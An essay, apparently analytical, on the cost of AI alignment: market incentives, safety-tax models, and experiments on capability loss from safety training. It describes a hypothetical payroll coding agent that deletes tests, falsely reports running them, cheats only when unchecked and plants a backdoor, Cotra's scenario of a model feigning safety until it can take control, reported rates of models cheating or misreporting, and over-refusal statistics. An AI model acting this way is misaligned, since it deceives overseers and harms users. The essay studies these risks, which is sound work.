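AE Studio, a company that works on neglected approaches to alignment, likens alignment methods that don't pay yet to clean energy. Research, public support and mass production cut the price of solar panels from about $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30 now. In 2015 Georgetown, a conservative city in Texas, decided to switch to renewable power because wind and solar offered lower and steadier costs. AE Studio expects investment to do something similar for alignment, and proposes government programmes to fund high-risk research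 that companies ignore.

This is a reasonable claim about how running costs could fall, but it offers less support to the idea that developers will want alignment anyway. Solar power took about fifty years to get that cheap, with a lot of government help, and a careful AI developer may have far less time. A city that buys solar power can also read a meter to check that it got the electricity it paid for, and it gets cleaner air whether or not anyone there cares about it. Nobody has a way to measure whether a very capable AI system would behave well if it could get away with behaving badly. Without such a measure, public money meant for alignment could also go to ordinary product research under another name. AE Studio itself thinks today's profitable techniques are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligence.

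Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, expects customers and regulators to shape the values of future AI systems more than their developers' personal values do. Companies usually give customers what they want, and lose business when they don't. Barnett expects today's products to become gradually more general and capable under these same pressures. He thinks many people accept that the pressures apply to current chatbots but imagine that a separate general AI will arrive later, with values chosen by whichever team builds it first. He allows for exceptions, since a few companies might dominate the industry or a government might take it over.

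Barnett's claim assumes that somebody has solved the technical problem of alignment. The market may well influence which values developers choose for a system, but only if they know how to install them. His expectation of gradual progress does add to the case for cheap safety. If AI improves without a sudden break, customers can complain about each generation's faults before the next, more powerful one arrives. On Soares's view, a sudden jump in ability makes the old methods fail, so those complaints would have been about a different system from the one developers need to align.

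### Failures that customers don't see

The main objection is to the argument's second step, that customers notice failures. Customers pay to remove the failures they can see, but a sufficient solution must also deal with failures that are too rare for most customers to encounter, leave no visible trace, or appear only later, when the system has more power and fewer people watching it.

A fault can be so rare that almost no customer sees it. If a system does something terrible once in a million tasks, a customer who gives it 10,000 tasks has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it happen. A developer with a thousand such customers should expect about ten cases, and might learn of the problem if customers recognise and report it. But those reports would come too late if a single case can cause a catastrophe.

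Ajeya Cotra considered a more troubling possibility in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). An imaginary company, Magma, uses human feedback on many kinds of task to train a model called Alex to do scientific research. Magma makes what she calls a "naive safety effort", in which staff reward honest, helpful behaviour and penalise harmful behaviour. When they find a fault, such as deceptive answers to certain questions, they add training examples that tempt Alex to repeat it and penalise Alex when it does. They then test Alex on temptations they left out of the training. Companies already improve their AI products in much this way.

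Cotra expects this to work on every fault that people can understand and test for. Alex would stop making prejudiced remarks and deleting entire codebases by mistake, so Magma could sell it. But Alex would also have learned to exploit its raters' mistakes. As long as Magma can shut it down, Alex's best strategy is to look safe. Once many copies of Alex are doing research too quickly for anyone to follow, its best strategy may be to take control.

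Customers would get little warning of a takeover. Larger models usually apply what they learned in training more reliably to new situations, so everyday faults should become rarer as models grow. Cotra expects the risk of a takeover to grow at the same time, because models also learn to please raters by any available means, and larger models would do that more reliably too.

Her conclusion depends on three assumptions: that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training keeps working as they do, and that they make only the naive effort. She adopted these assumptions to see where they led and didn't argue that all three would hold. She thinks avoiding a takeover probably takes specific measures beyond ordinary product work, but says she isn't claiming that it is inherently extremely difficult. Her argument therefore gives a reason to think that customers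 won't pay for sufficient safety even if it is cheap, but it is no evidence that sufficient safety is expensive.

### A coding agent that cheats on its tests

Suppose a payroll company buys a coding agent and asks it to fix a function that calculates income tax. Three automated tests check the function, each at a different income. The agent's training rewarded it for making tests pass, and it can make these three pass without fixing the function.

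| What the agent does | Would the buyer notice? |
|---|---|
| It deletes the test that fails | Yes, as soon as anyone reads the list of changes |
| It writes code that returns the right tax for the three tested incomes and nonsense for the rest | Yes, by the next payday |
| It reports that it ran tests that it skipped | Yes, when somebody runs them |
| It gets a rare case wrong and switches off the error message | Perhaps months later, when it would look like an ordinary bug |
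| It works honestly when it expects a check and cheats when it doesn't | No, because the checks find nothing wrong |
| It leaves itself a way back into the payroll system | Not until it uses it, unless a security specialist happens to look |

Deleted tests and nonsense payslips cost the buyer money within weeks. The buyer complains, and the developer has a strong reason to respond. But the developer may draw the wrong conclusion from the results of that response. Suppose the agent cheats on 100 in every 1,000 tasks, and buyers catch 80 of the cheats. The developer penalises cheating in training, and afterwards buyers catch only 16 cheats in every 1,000 tasks.

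The agent may now cheat on just 20 tasks, with buyers still catching four-fifths of the cheats, so that undetected cheats have fallen from 20 to 4. Or it may still cheat on 100 tasks but hide it much better, so that undetected cheats have risen from 20 to 84. Buyers see the same 80 percent drop in complaints in both cases, and they will pay the same price for either agent.

Buyers could tell these agents apart with an audit. If experts checked the code from 50 randomly chosen tasks line by line and caught every cheat, they would expect to find one from the reformed agent and five from the secretive one. Few buyers would commission such an audit just after their complaints had fallen by 80 percent. It also wouldn't expose an agent that hasn't cheated yet because it is waiting for a better opportunity.

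### Safe enough to sell

A developer might know about the hidden failures and still not pay to remove them. Guest and colleagues give several reasons. One is competition from developers who spend less on safety. Progress on reducing risk is harder to measure than progress on usefulness, which shows up in sales and test scores. And a company may collect much of the profit from a system while other people bear most of the damage if it goes wrong.

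The last of these can make a partial improvement worse than none. For example, releasing a system might earn its developer $5 billion and benefit society as a whole, including the developer, by $50 billion. A catastrophe would destroy the developer, which is worth $100 billion, and do $100 trillion of damage in total. On average, the developer gains from a release if the chance of catastrophe is below 5 percent, but society gains only if it is below 0.05 percent.

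Guest and colleagues call the range in between a "dangerous valley". If the risk is 6 percent, the developer keeps the system off the market out of self-interest. Alignment work that reduces the risk to 4 percent makes the release profitable, and society's expected loss rises from zero to almost $4 trillion. The developer still has some reason to make the system safer after release. But each further percentage point of risk reduction is worth $1 billion to the developer and $1 trillion to society as a whole, so the developer will stop paying for safety long before society would want it to. Guest and colleagues suggest licences, which would let a regulator block a release that is profitable but too risky.

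In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI safety, describes a similar trap that arises when decision-makers don't understand a problem. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't allow a system's release until somebody solves it. An illegible problem is one they are likely to overlook or misunderstand, though specialists may know all about it. In the payroll example, a security researcher could explain how the agent can get back into the system, but the problem remains illegible if the executive who approves the release doesn't see why it matters.

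Dai concludes that working on highly legible problems may not reduce existential risk, and may even increase it. Suppose a legible problem will take five years to solve at the current pace and an illegible one will take four. Leaders won't release the system until the legible problem is solved, and by then researchers will have solved both. If extra funding lets researchers solve the legible problem in two years, leaders will release the system two years before the illegible one is solved. Dai would rather see people explain illegible problems to decision-makers, which he thinks is almost as valuable as solving them. His follow-up list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes the difficulty of winning an AI race while keeping to safety constraints. If he is right to include it, many decision-makers don't yet understand the alignment tax.

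Commenters questioned whether leaders wait for the problems they understand to be solved. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders will release or buy a system with an obvious fault, solving obvious faults won't bring releases forward by much, and Dai has less to worry about. But that would also weaken the incentive argument, which relies on customers rejecting systems with such faults.

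People disagree about whether the history of human feedback supports Dai's view. Patel put it to Christiano that the method had helped create ChatGPT, which had drawn billions of dollars into AI. Christiano agreed that slower progress would be better on balance, but he thought that alignment work significantly reduces the risk of a takeover before it speeds AI up by as much as a year. Dai also reconstructs an argument of Christiano's that researchers may need to align today's models first, to gain the knowledge and skill for the less legible problem of aligning much more capable ones. If so, the commercial work is a necessary stage. Dai responds by asking whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

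### When customers might pay for a deeper fix

Even if customers see only some failures, defenders of the incentive argument can still expect those failures to create demand for better safety. The Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, is a loose precedent. It was blatantly misaligned when Microsoft released it in 2023, but it did little harm and made many more people aware of the problem. Guest and colleagues observe that Microsoft could apparently have prevented much of the bad behaviour with human feedback, and that it may have been better for the world that it didn't.

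This argument holds in general only if visible failures appear before any system can do irreparable harm and share a cause with the hidden ones. Developers must also treat the visible failures as evidence about that cause. The Bing case complicates the argument because an easy patch was available that would have removed both the embarrassment and the warning.

Cotra doubts that developers would respond well. If Magma caught Alex bypassing its security, the easiest response would be to penalise it severely in training, which would favour a model patient enough to wait until it could succeed. She also expects the evidence to stay ambiguous for years, because people who trust ordinary training and people who fear a takeover both predict that unwanted behaviour will become rarer. The first group expects developers to train it out, while the second expects a clever model to learn what the tests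 look for. With enormous profits or a military advantage at stake, companies and governments would be tempted to believe that the training had worked.

Customers might learn of the danger from experiments instead of accidents. If researchers showed AI systems in a laboratory carrying out careful plans to seize power, customers might start to worry that their own system would one day steal from them. They would then have a selfish reason to prefer a safer one. That motive is stronger than the one for buying from companies with good environmental ratings, which seem to affect sales only slightly. But perhaps fewer than 500 people in the world could check a developer's technical argument that its system is aligned. Everyone else would have to rely on a regulator or a government institute, which would need a reliable way to tell safe systems from unsafe ones, because developers might otherwise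 find it cheaper to make a system look safe than to make it safe.

The other hope is that one method will remove both kinds of failure. If the payroll company's agent were really trying to do what its buyer wanted, it would not delete tests or leave itself hidden access. Buyers would pay to stop the deletions, and everyone would be protected from the hidden access at no extra cost. Some research aims at both kinds of failure. "AI Safety via Debate", for example, presents debate between AI systems as a route to safety and also describes how it could make image classification more accurate.

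Such a method would have to change what the system is trying to do, not just what its overseers catch, and keep working as systems became more capable. Human feedback may fail both requirements. One reader of Dai's essay thinks human feedback makes the illegible problems worse, which fits Wentworth's complaint that it rewards answers that fool the people rating them.

The method also has to compete with cheaper patches. Suppose a patch that stops nearly all complaints costs $10 million, and a deeper fix that also removes the hidden failures costs $50 million. Customers who see only the complaints will pay the same for either, so a developer guided by sales would buy the patch unless the deeper fix fell below $10 million or the patch stopped working. The patch could stop working for an agent that works alone for a day, because it makes more choices than anyone can list. At some point it may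 be cheaper to give the agent the right aim than to penalise every way of cheating. Nobody has shown where that point lies, or that developers would reach it before their systems became dangerous.

Guest and colleagues advise governments and charities to fund the work that reduces large-scale risk the most relative to the usefulness it adds, because companies will probably pay for the rest. They suggest methods for detecting unfamiliar behavior in a system, and experiments on deliberately misaligned models. Research on honesty is harder to classify, because it could expose a system that deceives its makers but could also make a chatbot more accurate on everyday questions, and customers already pay for that accuracy.

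## Mathematical models of how the cost of safety grows

A government that funds the safety work companies neglect will want to know how much it could cost. Nobody can measure the cost of aligning a superintelligence, because none exists. Several people have instead built simple models of how the cost might change as AI becomes more capable. Their conclusions range from a temporary burden to an impossible task, and each depends mostly on a few assumptions.

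### Safety tax functions

People who talk about "solving" alignment seem to expect spending on safety to stop eventually, while people who talk about a safety tax seem to expect it to continue forever. Owen Cotton-Barratt tried to reconcile these views in his 2024 essay *Safety tax functions* by letting the tax vary with the power of the technology.

His function gives the level of safety S needed to avert the danger at each level of capability C. He measures both by total investment so far, in dollars or months of research, and the tax is S divided by C. If developers have spent $100 billion making AI more capable, and using it safely takes $10 billion of safety work, the tax is 10 percent.

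For some problems, the required investment levels off. Once engineers had error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal, they could keep using them with little further investment. In computer security, the required investment keeps rising because every advance in computing gives attackers new ways in. Most problems show both patterns to some degree. Error-correcting codes still make every message slightly longer, and many individual security holes can be fixed permanently.

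Suppose an alignment method costs $60 billion to discover, and using it adds 5 percent to whatever developers spend on capability. The alignment tax, which is the total cost of alignment as a share of capability spending, is 65 percent when developers have spent $100 billion on capability, 11 percent at $1 trillion, and 5.6 percent at $10 trillion. As spending grows further, the tax approaches 5 percent because the discovery cost is fixed.

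Cotton-Barratt expects many dangerous technologies to follow a similar path. Weak versions need little safety work. As the technology becomes dangerous, people have to pay for safety research as well as precautions, and the safety tax peaks. Once no important discoveries remain in capability or safety, the tax settles at the cost of the precautions. He allows for several peaks, or for none if researchers finish the safety work before the technology becomes fully efficient.

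He admits in a footnote that his S combines research costs with running costs, and thinks this matters little in practice. But this gives his curve the same weakness as measuring difficulty in years, because a peak of 65 percent could represent either a one-off research programme or checks that every developer has to repeat.

He thinks the height of the peak probably matters most to whether people manage to pay, but a sudden peak is also harder to pay for than a gradual one. Suppose developers have spent $100 billion on capability and $10 billion on safety. If the required tax jumps from 10 percent to 60 percent as they double their capability spending to $200 billion, they will need $120 billion of safety work in total. They then have to find another $110 billion for safety while spending another $100 billion on capability.

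Each level of acceptable risk has its own curve. When engineers understand a problem well, the curves lie close together, because they can reduce risk further just by adding some redundancy. For AI, the curves may be far apart. For example, a tax of 10 percent might keep the chance of catastrophe below one in ten, but keeping it below one in a hundred might take a tax of 200 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, so a government can't yet use the curves to decide how much to spend.

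### Where the peak might be

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax for AI to be low while systems are about as good as people at research and strategy, to peak at mild to moderate superintelligence, and to be low again once the technology matures. He is not very confident of any of this.

He expects a low tax early on because a system no cleverer than a person has few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. It would struggle to build up power of its own, or to secretly assemble enough computers to rival a leading AI company. It might try to steer such a company from within, but the company has all the physical power and can watch for such attempts.

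But looking out for it is part of the tax, so the early tax is low only if companies already pay some of that tax. Cotton-Barratt also counts only the harm that early systems could do directly. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a less direct danger. AI systems that help to align their successors could produce a convincing but mistaken safety assessment without intending to deceive anyone, and people might then release a dangerous successor. Checking the research of human-level systems could therefore be expensive even if the systems themselves pose little threat.

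In the middle period, systems are powerful enough to take over, and people are still learning how to align them. AI is doing much of the research, and may be much better at some kinds than others. Suppose developers need one unit of safety research for every ten units of capabilities research. If AI makes each dollar of capabilities research ten times as productive and each dollar of safety research only twice as productive, the safety tax rises from 10 to 50 percent of capabilities spending. If the gains are reversed, it falls to 2 percent.

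Cotton-Barratt concedes that uneven progress could favour either kind of research, but he thinks capabilities research will be easier to automate at first, partly because safety research may need a philosophical competence that early systems lack. Like Bowkis and colleagues, he also thinks the results of capabilities research are easier to measure. The height of the predicted peak therefore depends partly on whether researchers find a measure that closely tracks alignment.

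Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to fall later because there must be some way to build a mind that thinks usefully and safely. The first such minds may need constant supervision, but researchers should find designs that need less. Moderately superintelligent systems should work out much of the general theory, and because these systems are dangerous, people will get plenty of practice aligning them.

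Even if a safe, useful mind is possible, it may cost more or be less capable than an unsafe one. Alignment might also resemble computer security, with each generation of systems bringing new faults. Cotton-Barratt accepts that a new kind of AI could make old practices obsolete, though he expects some general lessons to still apply. People also have to get through the middle period first, because that is when they learn most of what makes the later tax low.

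One reader questioned the philosophical competence of later systems, and gave only a 30 to 40 percent chance that an aligned superintelligence would avoid catastrophic philosophical mistakes without special effort from its developers. Cotton-Barratt answered that he meant only the ability to reason well about questions that have factual answers nobody can yet test. He thinks that if developers keep systems aligned until the systems have this ability, alignment is much less likely to fail later.

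### Costs that grow as a power of capability

Researchers have found that the errors of language models shrink with size according to simple equations called scaling laws. In October 2026, Jeremy Canale (2026) proposed a similar equation for the cost of safety in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*:

B = aN^α

N is a measure of capability, such as a model's size or the computing power used to train it. B is the burden, the effort required for a given method to keep one kind of failure, such as flattery, at a fixed tolerated rate. The number a sets the size of the burden, and the exponent α sets how fast it grows with N.

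If a developer's budget grows in proportion to N, the share spent on this burden is proportional to N^(α − 1). Suppose the share is 5 percent today and capability grows a hundredfold. If α is 0.6, the share is multiplied by 100^(−0.4), or about 0.16, and falls to about 0.8 percent. If α is 1, it stays at 5 percent. If α is 1.3, it is multiplied by 100^0.3, or about 4, and rises to about 20 percent.

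Whether a safety burden with an exponent above 1 takes up a growing share of the budget depends on which budget it is compared with. Its share grows if the budget grows in proportion to N, but can shrink if the budget grows faster. Suppose N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Developers who want to use computing power efficiently increase the training data in proportion to the parameters, so the computing budget grows roughly as N². If N increased 100-fold, a burden with an exponent of 1.3 would then fall from 5 percent of the budget to 0.2 percent.

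Developers have to control many kinds of failure, and the one whose cost grows fastest eventually accounts for most of the cost of safety. Suppose controlling flattery takes 4.9 percent of the budget today and its cost grows with an exponent of 0.6, while controlling reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring of its work, takes only 0.1 percent but has an exponent of 1.3.

| Growth in capability | Flattery | Reward hacking | Total share of budget |
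|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 100 times | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 times | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.02% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

A developer who watched only the first hundredfold of growth would see safety getting cheaper. Extrapolating that trend to the last row would give a total of about 0.06 percent, roughly a hundredth of the true figure. Canale proves that when the total is a sum of fixed power laws with different exponents, measurements on small models always underestimate how fast the total will grow for large ones.

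This sum includes only failures that somebody corrects, so a developer that doesn't notice the worst failures can believe that safety costs little.

Canale illustrates both problems with a toy model, which is also a browser game. In it, an AI model repeatedly doubles in size, and every correction permanently uses up some of its capacity. In one version, most failures are corrected and the exponent looks like about 1 on average, but it is 1.15 for reward hacking. The free share of capacity grows from 53 percent to 61 percent, then shrinks until, by the 22nd round, the model doesn't have enough capacity for its corrections. A player who estimated the exponent from the early rounds would get 0.91 and see no reason to worry. Deception grows even faster than reward hacking, but the game's ordinary checks never detect it, so measured alignment stays at 100 percent while true alignment falls.

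Canale chose these growth rates for illustration, so the game isn't evidence that real costs grow this way. Real corrections also don't permanently use up capacity, and developers largely retrain their larger models. Canale shows that the fastest-growing failure still dominates even without any build-up from round to round, as long as the costs of correcting different failures add together. The costs may not always add, because one round of training can fix a whole family of failures.

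The exponent depends on the method as well as on the failure, so a new method can change both a and α. Suppose the current method takes 5 percent of the budget and has an exponent of 1.3. Halving a lowers the share to 2.5 percent, but the share returns to 5 percent once capability has grown tenfold. A different method might take 10 percent today and have an exponent of 0.6. After hundredfold growth, it would take 1.6 percent of the budget, while the original method would take 20 percent, so a company that compared only current costs would choose the wrong method.

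Canale's equation can't produce the peak that Cotton-Barratt predicts unless developers find new methods. A sum of fixed power laws can fall as a share of the budget and later rise, as in the table, but it can't rise and later fall. Cotton-Barratt predicts a peak because he assumes that research will keep finding better methods. Canale's equation applies while developers keep using their existing methods, and it leaves out the cost of discovering others. Canale has measured exponents below 1 for some visible faults in open models, but makes no claim about the most advanced systems.

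### Harder research and automated researchers

Martin, who devised the ten-level scale of difficulty, argued in 2024 that each step up the scale makes alignment research more expensive because the methods become more sophisticated. Researchers also can't yet observe the failures they are trying to prevent, so they have to work with artificial examples that may mislead them.

He expects the cost of verifying that a method has worked to grow exponentially. At the easy levels, good scores on truthfulness tests and a high refusal rate on dangerous requests are enough. At the hard levels, even long, realistic simulations and inspections of a model's internal workings could be falsely reassuring.

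The two costs can multiply. If a level 7 method takes 16 times as many attempts as a level 3 method, and each attempt costs 16 times as much to check, checking costs 256 times as much in total. Martin gives no such figures, and his curve is based on his judgement about the shape of the problem rather than on data.

Commenters on his post considered whether automation could slow the growth in costs. In the worst case, costs would rise exponentially with difficulty, and automation might reduce that to a steady increase. In the best case, AI would do all the extra work, and the most advanced methods would take no more human effort than the simplest. Martin agreed that automation could help. He imagined people using scalable oversight, at level 4, to align systems that then automate interpretability research, at level 6. People would then have to solve only a level 4 problem themselves.

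Automation already makes some alignment research very cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI agents try to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery, in small open models. An agent would propose a training method, train a model for about half an hour, and check its scores on several safety tests. Methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks didn't count. The best methods reduced every fault, including on a test the agents had never seen, and also worked on larger models.

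Experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one for each. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, against $150 for a person. Running a team of five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the computing power for training, which is less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

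Chen and colleagues chose these faults because tests for them already existed, so their work is near the easy end of Martin's scale, where verification takes little effort. A good score can also mislead. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier experiment in which a strong model learned from a weaker one. The score was the share of the gap between the weak teacher's ability and the strong model's full ability that the training closed. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in a week. Claude agents then closed 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000. But The Decoder reported in *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the results disappeared in production.

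Bowkis and colleagues expect such problems to get worse as AI takes over research that people struggle to judge, because training for human approval tends to leave the mistakes people are least likely to catch. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29 percent of the time. People can easily catch many of these errors today, but they might miss a subtle mistake in how an agent combined hundreds of experiments into one estimate of risk.

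If automation makes research cheap but verification stays expensive, the curve flattens less than one would expect from the drop in hourly rates. Suppose a project spends $10 million on research and $10 million on verification. Replacing people at $150 an hour with agents at $4 cuts the research bill to about $270,000, but the total falls by slightly less than half. With $2 million spent on research and $18 million on verification, the total would fall by only about 10 percent. Martin expects verification to be hardest at the top of the scale, which is where people would most need automation.

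### The rarity of safe policies

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that no amount of money can make highly capable AI safe through machine learning. One of its results is a simple count.

A system that receives four yes-or-no facts about its situation and must answer 0 or 1 can face 16 possible situations. A policy specifies an answer for every situation, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, possible policies. With m facts, there are 2^(2^m). Yao assumes that exactly one policy is safe, which is 1 in 65,536 with four facts and about 1 in 10^308 with ten.

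The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the assumption that only one policy is safe. Suppose only four of the 16 situations are dangerous, and either answer is acceptable in the other 12. Then 1 policy in 16 is safe. With ten facts and 1,024 situations, the fraction is still 1 in 16 if only four situations are dangerous. If a quarter of the 1,024 situations are dangerous, it is 1 in 2^256. Safe policies may well be extremely rare, but how rare depends on how many situations have only one safe answer.

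A policy can be easy to find even if it is one in 10^308. In Yao's example, the only safe policy always answers 0, and a programmer could write it in one line.

Yao also argues that the settings that make a neural network reliably safe have zero volume among all possible settings, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. But the proof assumes that a network's margin of safety changes smoothly with its settings. A network with some margin to spare would then stay safe after any small enough change, so the safe settings around it would have nonzero volume. Yao's own experiment found safe policies without much trouble. Of 50,000 simple policies drawn at random, 186, or about one in 270, had less than a 1 percent chance of causing harm.

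Yao shows that checking a policy on every possible input is coNP-complete, which means no known method is always fast. Some policies are therefore very hard to check, but developers can try to build ones that are easy to check. A policy that always answers 0, for example, needs no search at all. Yao argues that developers should still plan for the worst case, because a capable system with bad aims would seek out the rare inputs where its safeguards fail. That is a good reason not to rely on average performance, but it doesn't make every design hard to verify.

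The proof also applies only when people tolerate less than one unsafe input in 2^m, where m is the number of yes-or-no facts the system takes in. With 30 facts, that limit is about one in a billion, which is the standard Yao expects society to demand. Real systems take in far more than 30 facts, so the proof covers only standards much stricter than one in a billion.

The larger problem with inferring cost from rarity is that developers train systems rather than guessing at random. If each guess succeeds with probability p, finding a success takes 1/p guesses on average (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*). Training uses each error to determine which way to adjust the network. In the case with ten facts, guessing a particular policy would take about 10^308 tries, but a teacher who knew the right answers could specify it with 1,024 examples.

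In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that randomly chosen parameters would behave almost identically to a trained language model. For Pythia 31M, a very small model, the chance is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, yet ordinary training produced the model.

A network is also more likely to learn some policies than others. Far more settings of the network produce a given simple policy than a given complicated one. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) reports that trained networks strongly favour simple functions, and that the design of the network explains most of this preference. Pakman and colleagues compared small trained image classifiers with randomly chosen ones that fitted the same examples. The advantage of training usually shrank as the number of examples grew from 30 to 600. Researchers still disagree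 about how much of the preference comes from the network's design and how much from training, but either way, counting every possible policy equally gives the wrong probabilities.

None of this shows that safe systems are cheap to find. Training can reach a rare policy only if the examples point towards it. Suppose people know the safe answer in 1,000 of the 1,024 situations and can't judge the other 24. Nearly 17 million policies match all 1,000 known answers, and which one the network learns depends on its inductive biases, such as a bias towards simple policies. If the safe policy is the simplest, training may find it at no extra cost. If the simplest policy is to give whatever answer people will approve of, more examples from the same 1,000 situations won't help, and developers will have to pay for a way to judge the other 24.

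## Experiments on what alignment training costs today's models

When people can judge a model's behaviour, researchers can measure how much general ability, if any, the model loses when it is trained to behave better. They test its abilities before and after the training. Most of these experiments use open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones and study faults that a written test can catch.

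### Before and after

Researchers usually measure the alignment tax by subtraction. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model's score on tests of general ability before safety training minus its score afterwards. If the score falls from 70 percent to 66 percent, the tax is 4 points, and if it rises from 70 percent to 72 percent, the tax is −2 points.

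Some definitions of the alignment tax ignore gains. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts any improvement as a tax of zero. If one model loses 2 points and another gains 2, the average tax by its formula is 1 point, though the average score hasn't changed.

A tax is also hard to interpret without knowing how much safer the method made the model. Suppose one method lowers a model's score by 2 points and leaves it answering 30 percent of harmful requests, while another lowers the score by 6 points and leaves it answering 1 percent. The first method's tax may be smaller only because it did less to reduce harmful answers. To compare the two taxes, a researcher would have to bring both models down to the same percentage of harmful requests answered.

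Canale therefore proposes to measure how much ability a model loses at a fixed level of safety, with a limit on how many harmless requests it may refuse. Without that limit, a model could reach the required safety level by refusing everything. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also calls for measuring safety and usefulness together, instead of assuming that a gain in one requires a loss in the other. That assumption is common enough to appear in definitions of the safety tax, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines as what safety training will "inevitably" take from general performance.

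Some papers also use "safety tax" to mean excess refusals. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, define it as how much more often a model refuses sensitive questions than harmless ones. They asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries, mostly in the Middle East and North Africa. The instruction-tuned models refused 23.9 percent of questions on sensitive subjects such as religious tolerance and domestic violence, and 12.4 percent on harmless subjects such as the importance of family. The tax is therefore 11.5 percentage points, though the sensitive group contained only 29 questions.

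A model can show one kind of tax without the other. In one 32-billion-parameter model, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9 to 36 percent over three stages of training, while the answers it did give became slightly more accurate. A test that ignored refusals would have missed this tax, even though users who wanted an answer would have noticed it. Zahraei and colleagues found no significant link between this tax and a model's size, and GPT-5 had almost none.

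### Early losses, and gains for larger models

In the best-known early case, InstructGPT, OpenAI found in 2022 that training from human feedback had made the model worse at some public language tests. Canale recounts in a review of the evidence that OpenAI greatly reduced this decline by mixing in some of the model's original training, in which it predicts ordinary text, though this required extra computing power.

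In the same year, Anthropic found that the alignment tax depended on model size. Training on human feedback made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable. It improved the scores of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, at least on tests without worked examples. This is a negative tax, but the evidence comes from one company's models and one kind of test. Part of the gain may simply be that a model trained to answer people gets better at answering test questions.

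*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) reports a similar-sounding change with model size, but one that involves no alignment training. Amin compared published scores for 63 base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. In a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, reasoning scores rose with size while truthfulness scores fell. Among larger models from several other families, the two scores rose together. Amin calls the conflict in small models an alignment tax and finds no such conflict in Qwen3, a newer family with more carefully chosen training data.

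These correlations may help developers choose a model to start from. They can't show what a given model would lose if it were trained to be more truthful, because Amin didn't train any models. Amin did try correcting models without training, by adding a single direction associated with truth to their internal activity as they ran. In models small enough to show the conflict, this corrected 60 percent of misaligned outputs.

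Another repair is to average a model's parameters from before and after safety training. The 2025 survey reports that Lin and colleagues found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that averaging worked best of the repairs they tried. But averaging can also make the model less safe. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues averaged a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its score for following instructions rose from 57 to 62, but its score for resisting harmful requests fell from 90 to 67.

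### Reasoning models that forgot how to reason

In 2025, researchers found much larger losses in models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and trained it to refuse harmful requests, using 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal examples contain a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, while SafeChain examples contain long reasoning before the answer.

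| Stage of training | Correct answers on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After learning to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Safety training lowered the model's reasoning score by 7 points with SafeChain and by 31 with DirectRefusal. After DirectRefusal, the model reasoned worse than it had before its reasoning training. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so almost all of the alignment tax was lost ability.

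After SafeChain training, the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions, and nobody measured how much more capability it would lose if further training cut that share to 0.8 percent. The results therefore don't show that SafeChain can make a model equally safe with less loss of capability.

The results also varied by model. SafeChain training lowered a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score on a test of graduate-level science by only 1 point and reduced its harmful answers from 51 to 42 percent. It lowered another model, LIMO, by 8 points on the same test, and LIMO's harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

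A harm score can improve because a model has become less capable. Huang and colleagues asked s1.1-32B for a particular Spanish swear word, and it worked out the answer. After training on SafeChain, the model still tried to answer but no longer found the right word.

They conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their experiment supports this only for safety data that gives the model no practice at solving problems. They suspect that examples closer to a model's own way of reasoning do less damage. That might explain why the DeepSeek model lost so little, since SafeChain came from a related model. Short thoughts may not be the cause of the damage, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites other work in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off. It also cites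 a method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning.

### Removing the part of the training that does the damage

Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that improves its score on the current task. A step that makes the model refuse more harmful requests can also disturb parameters the model needs for other tasks. Sun, Zhang and colleagues try to remove only the part of each step that interferes with those tasks.

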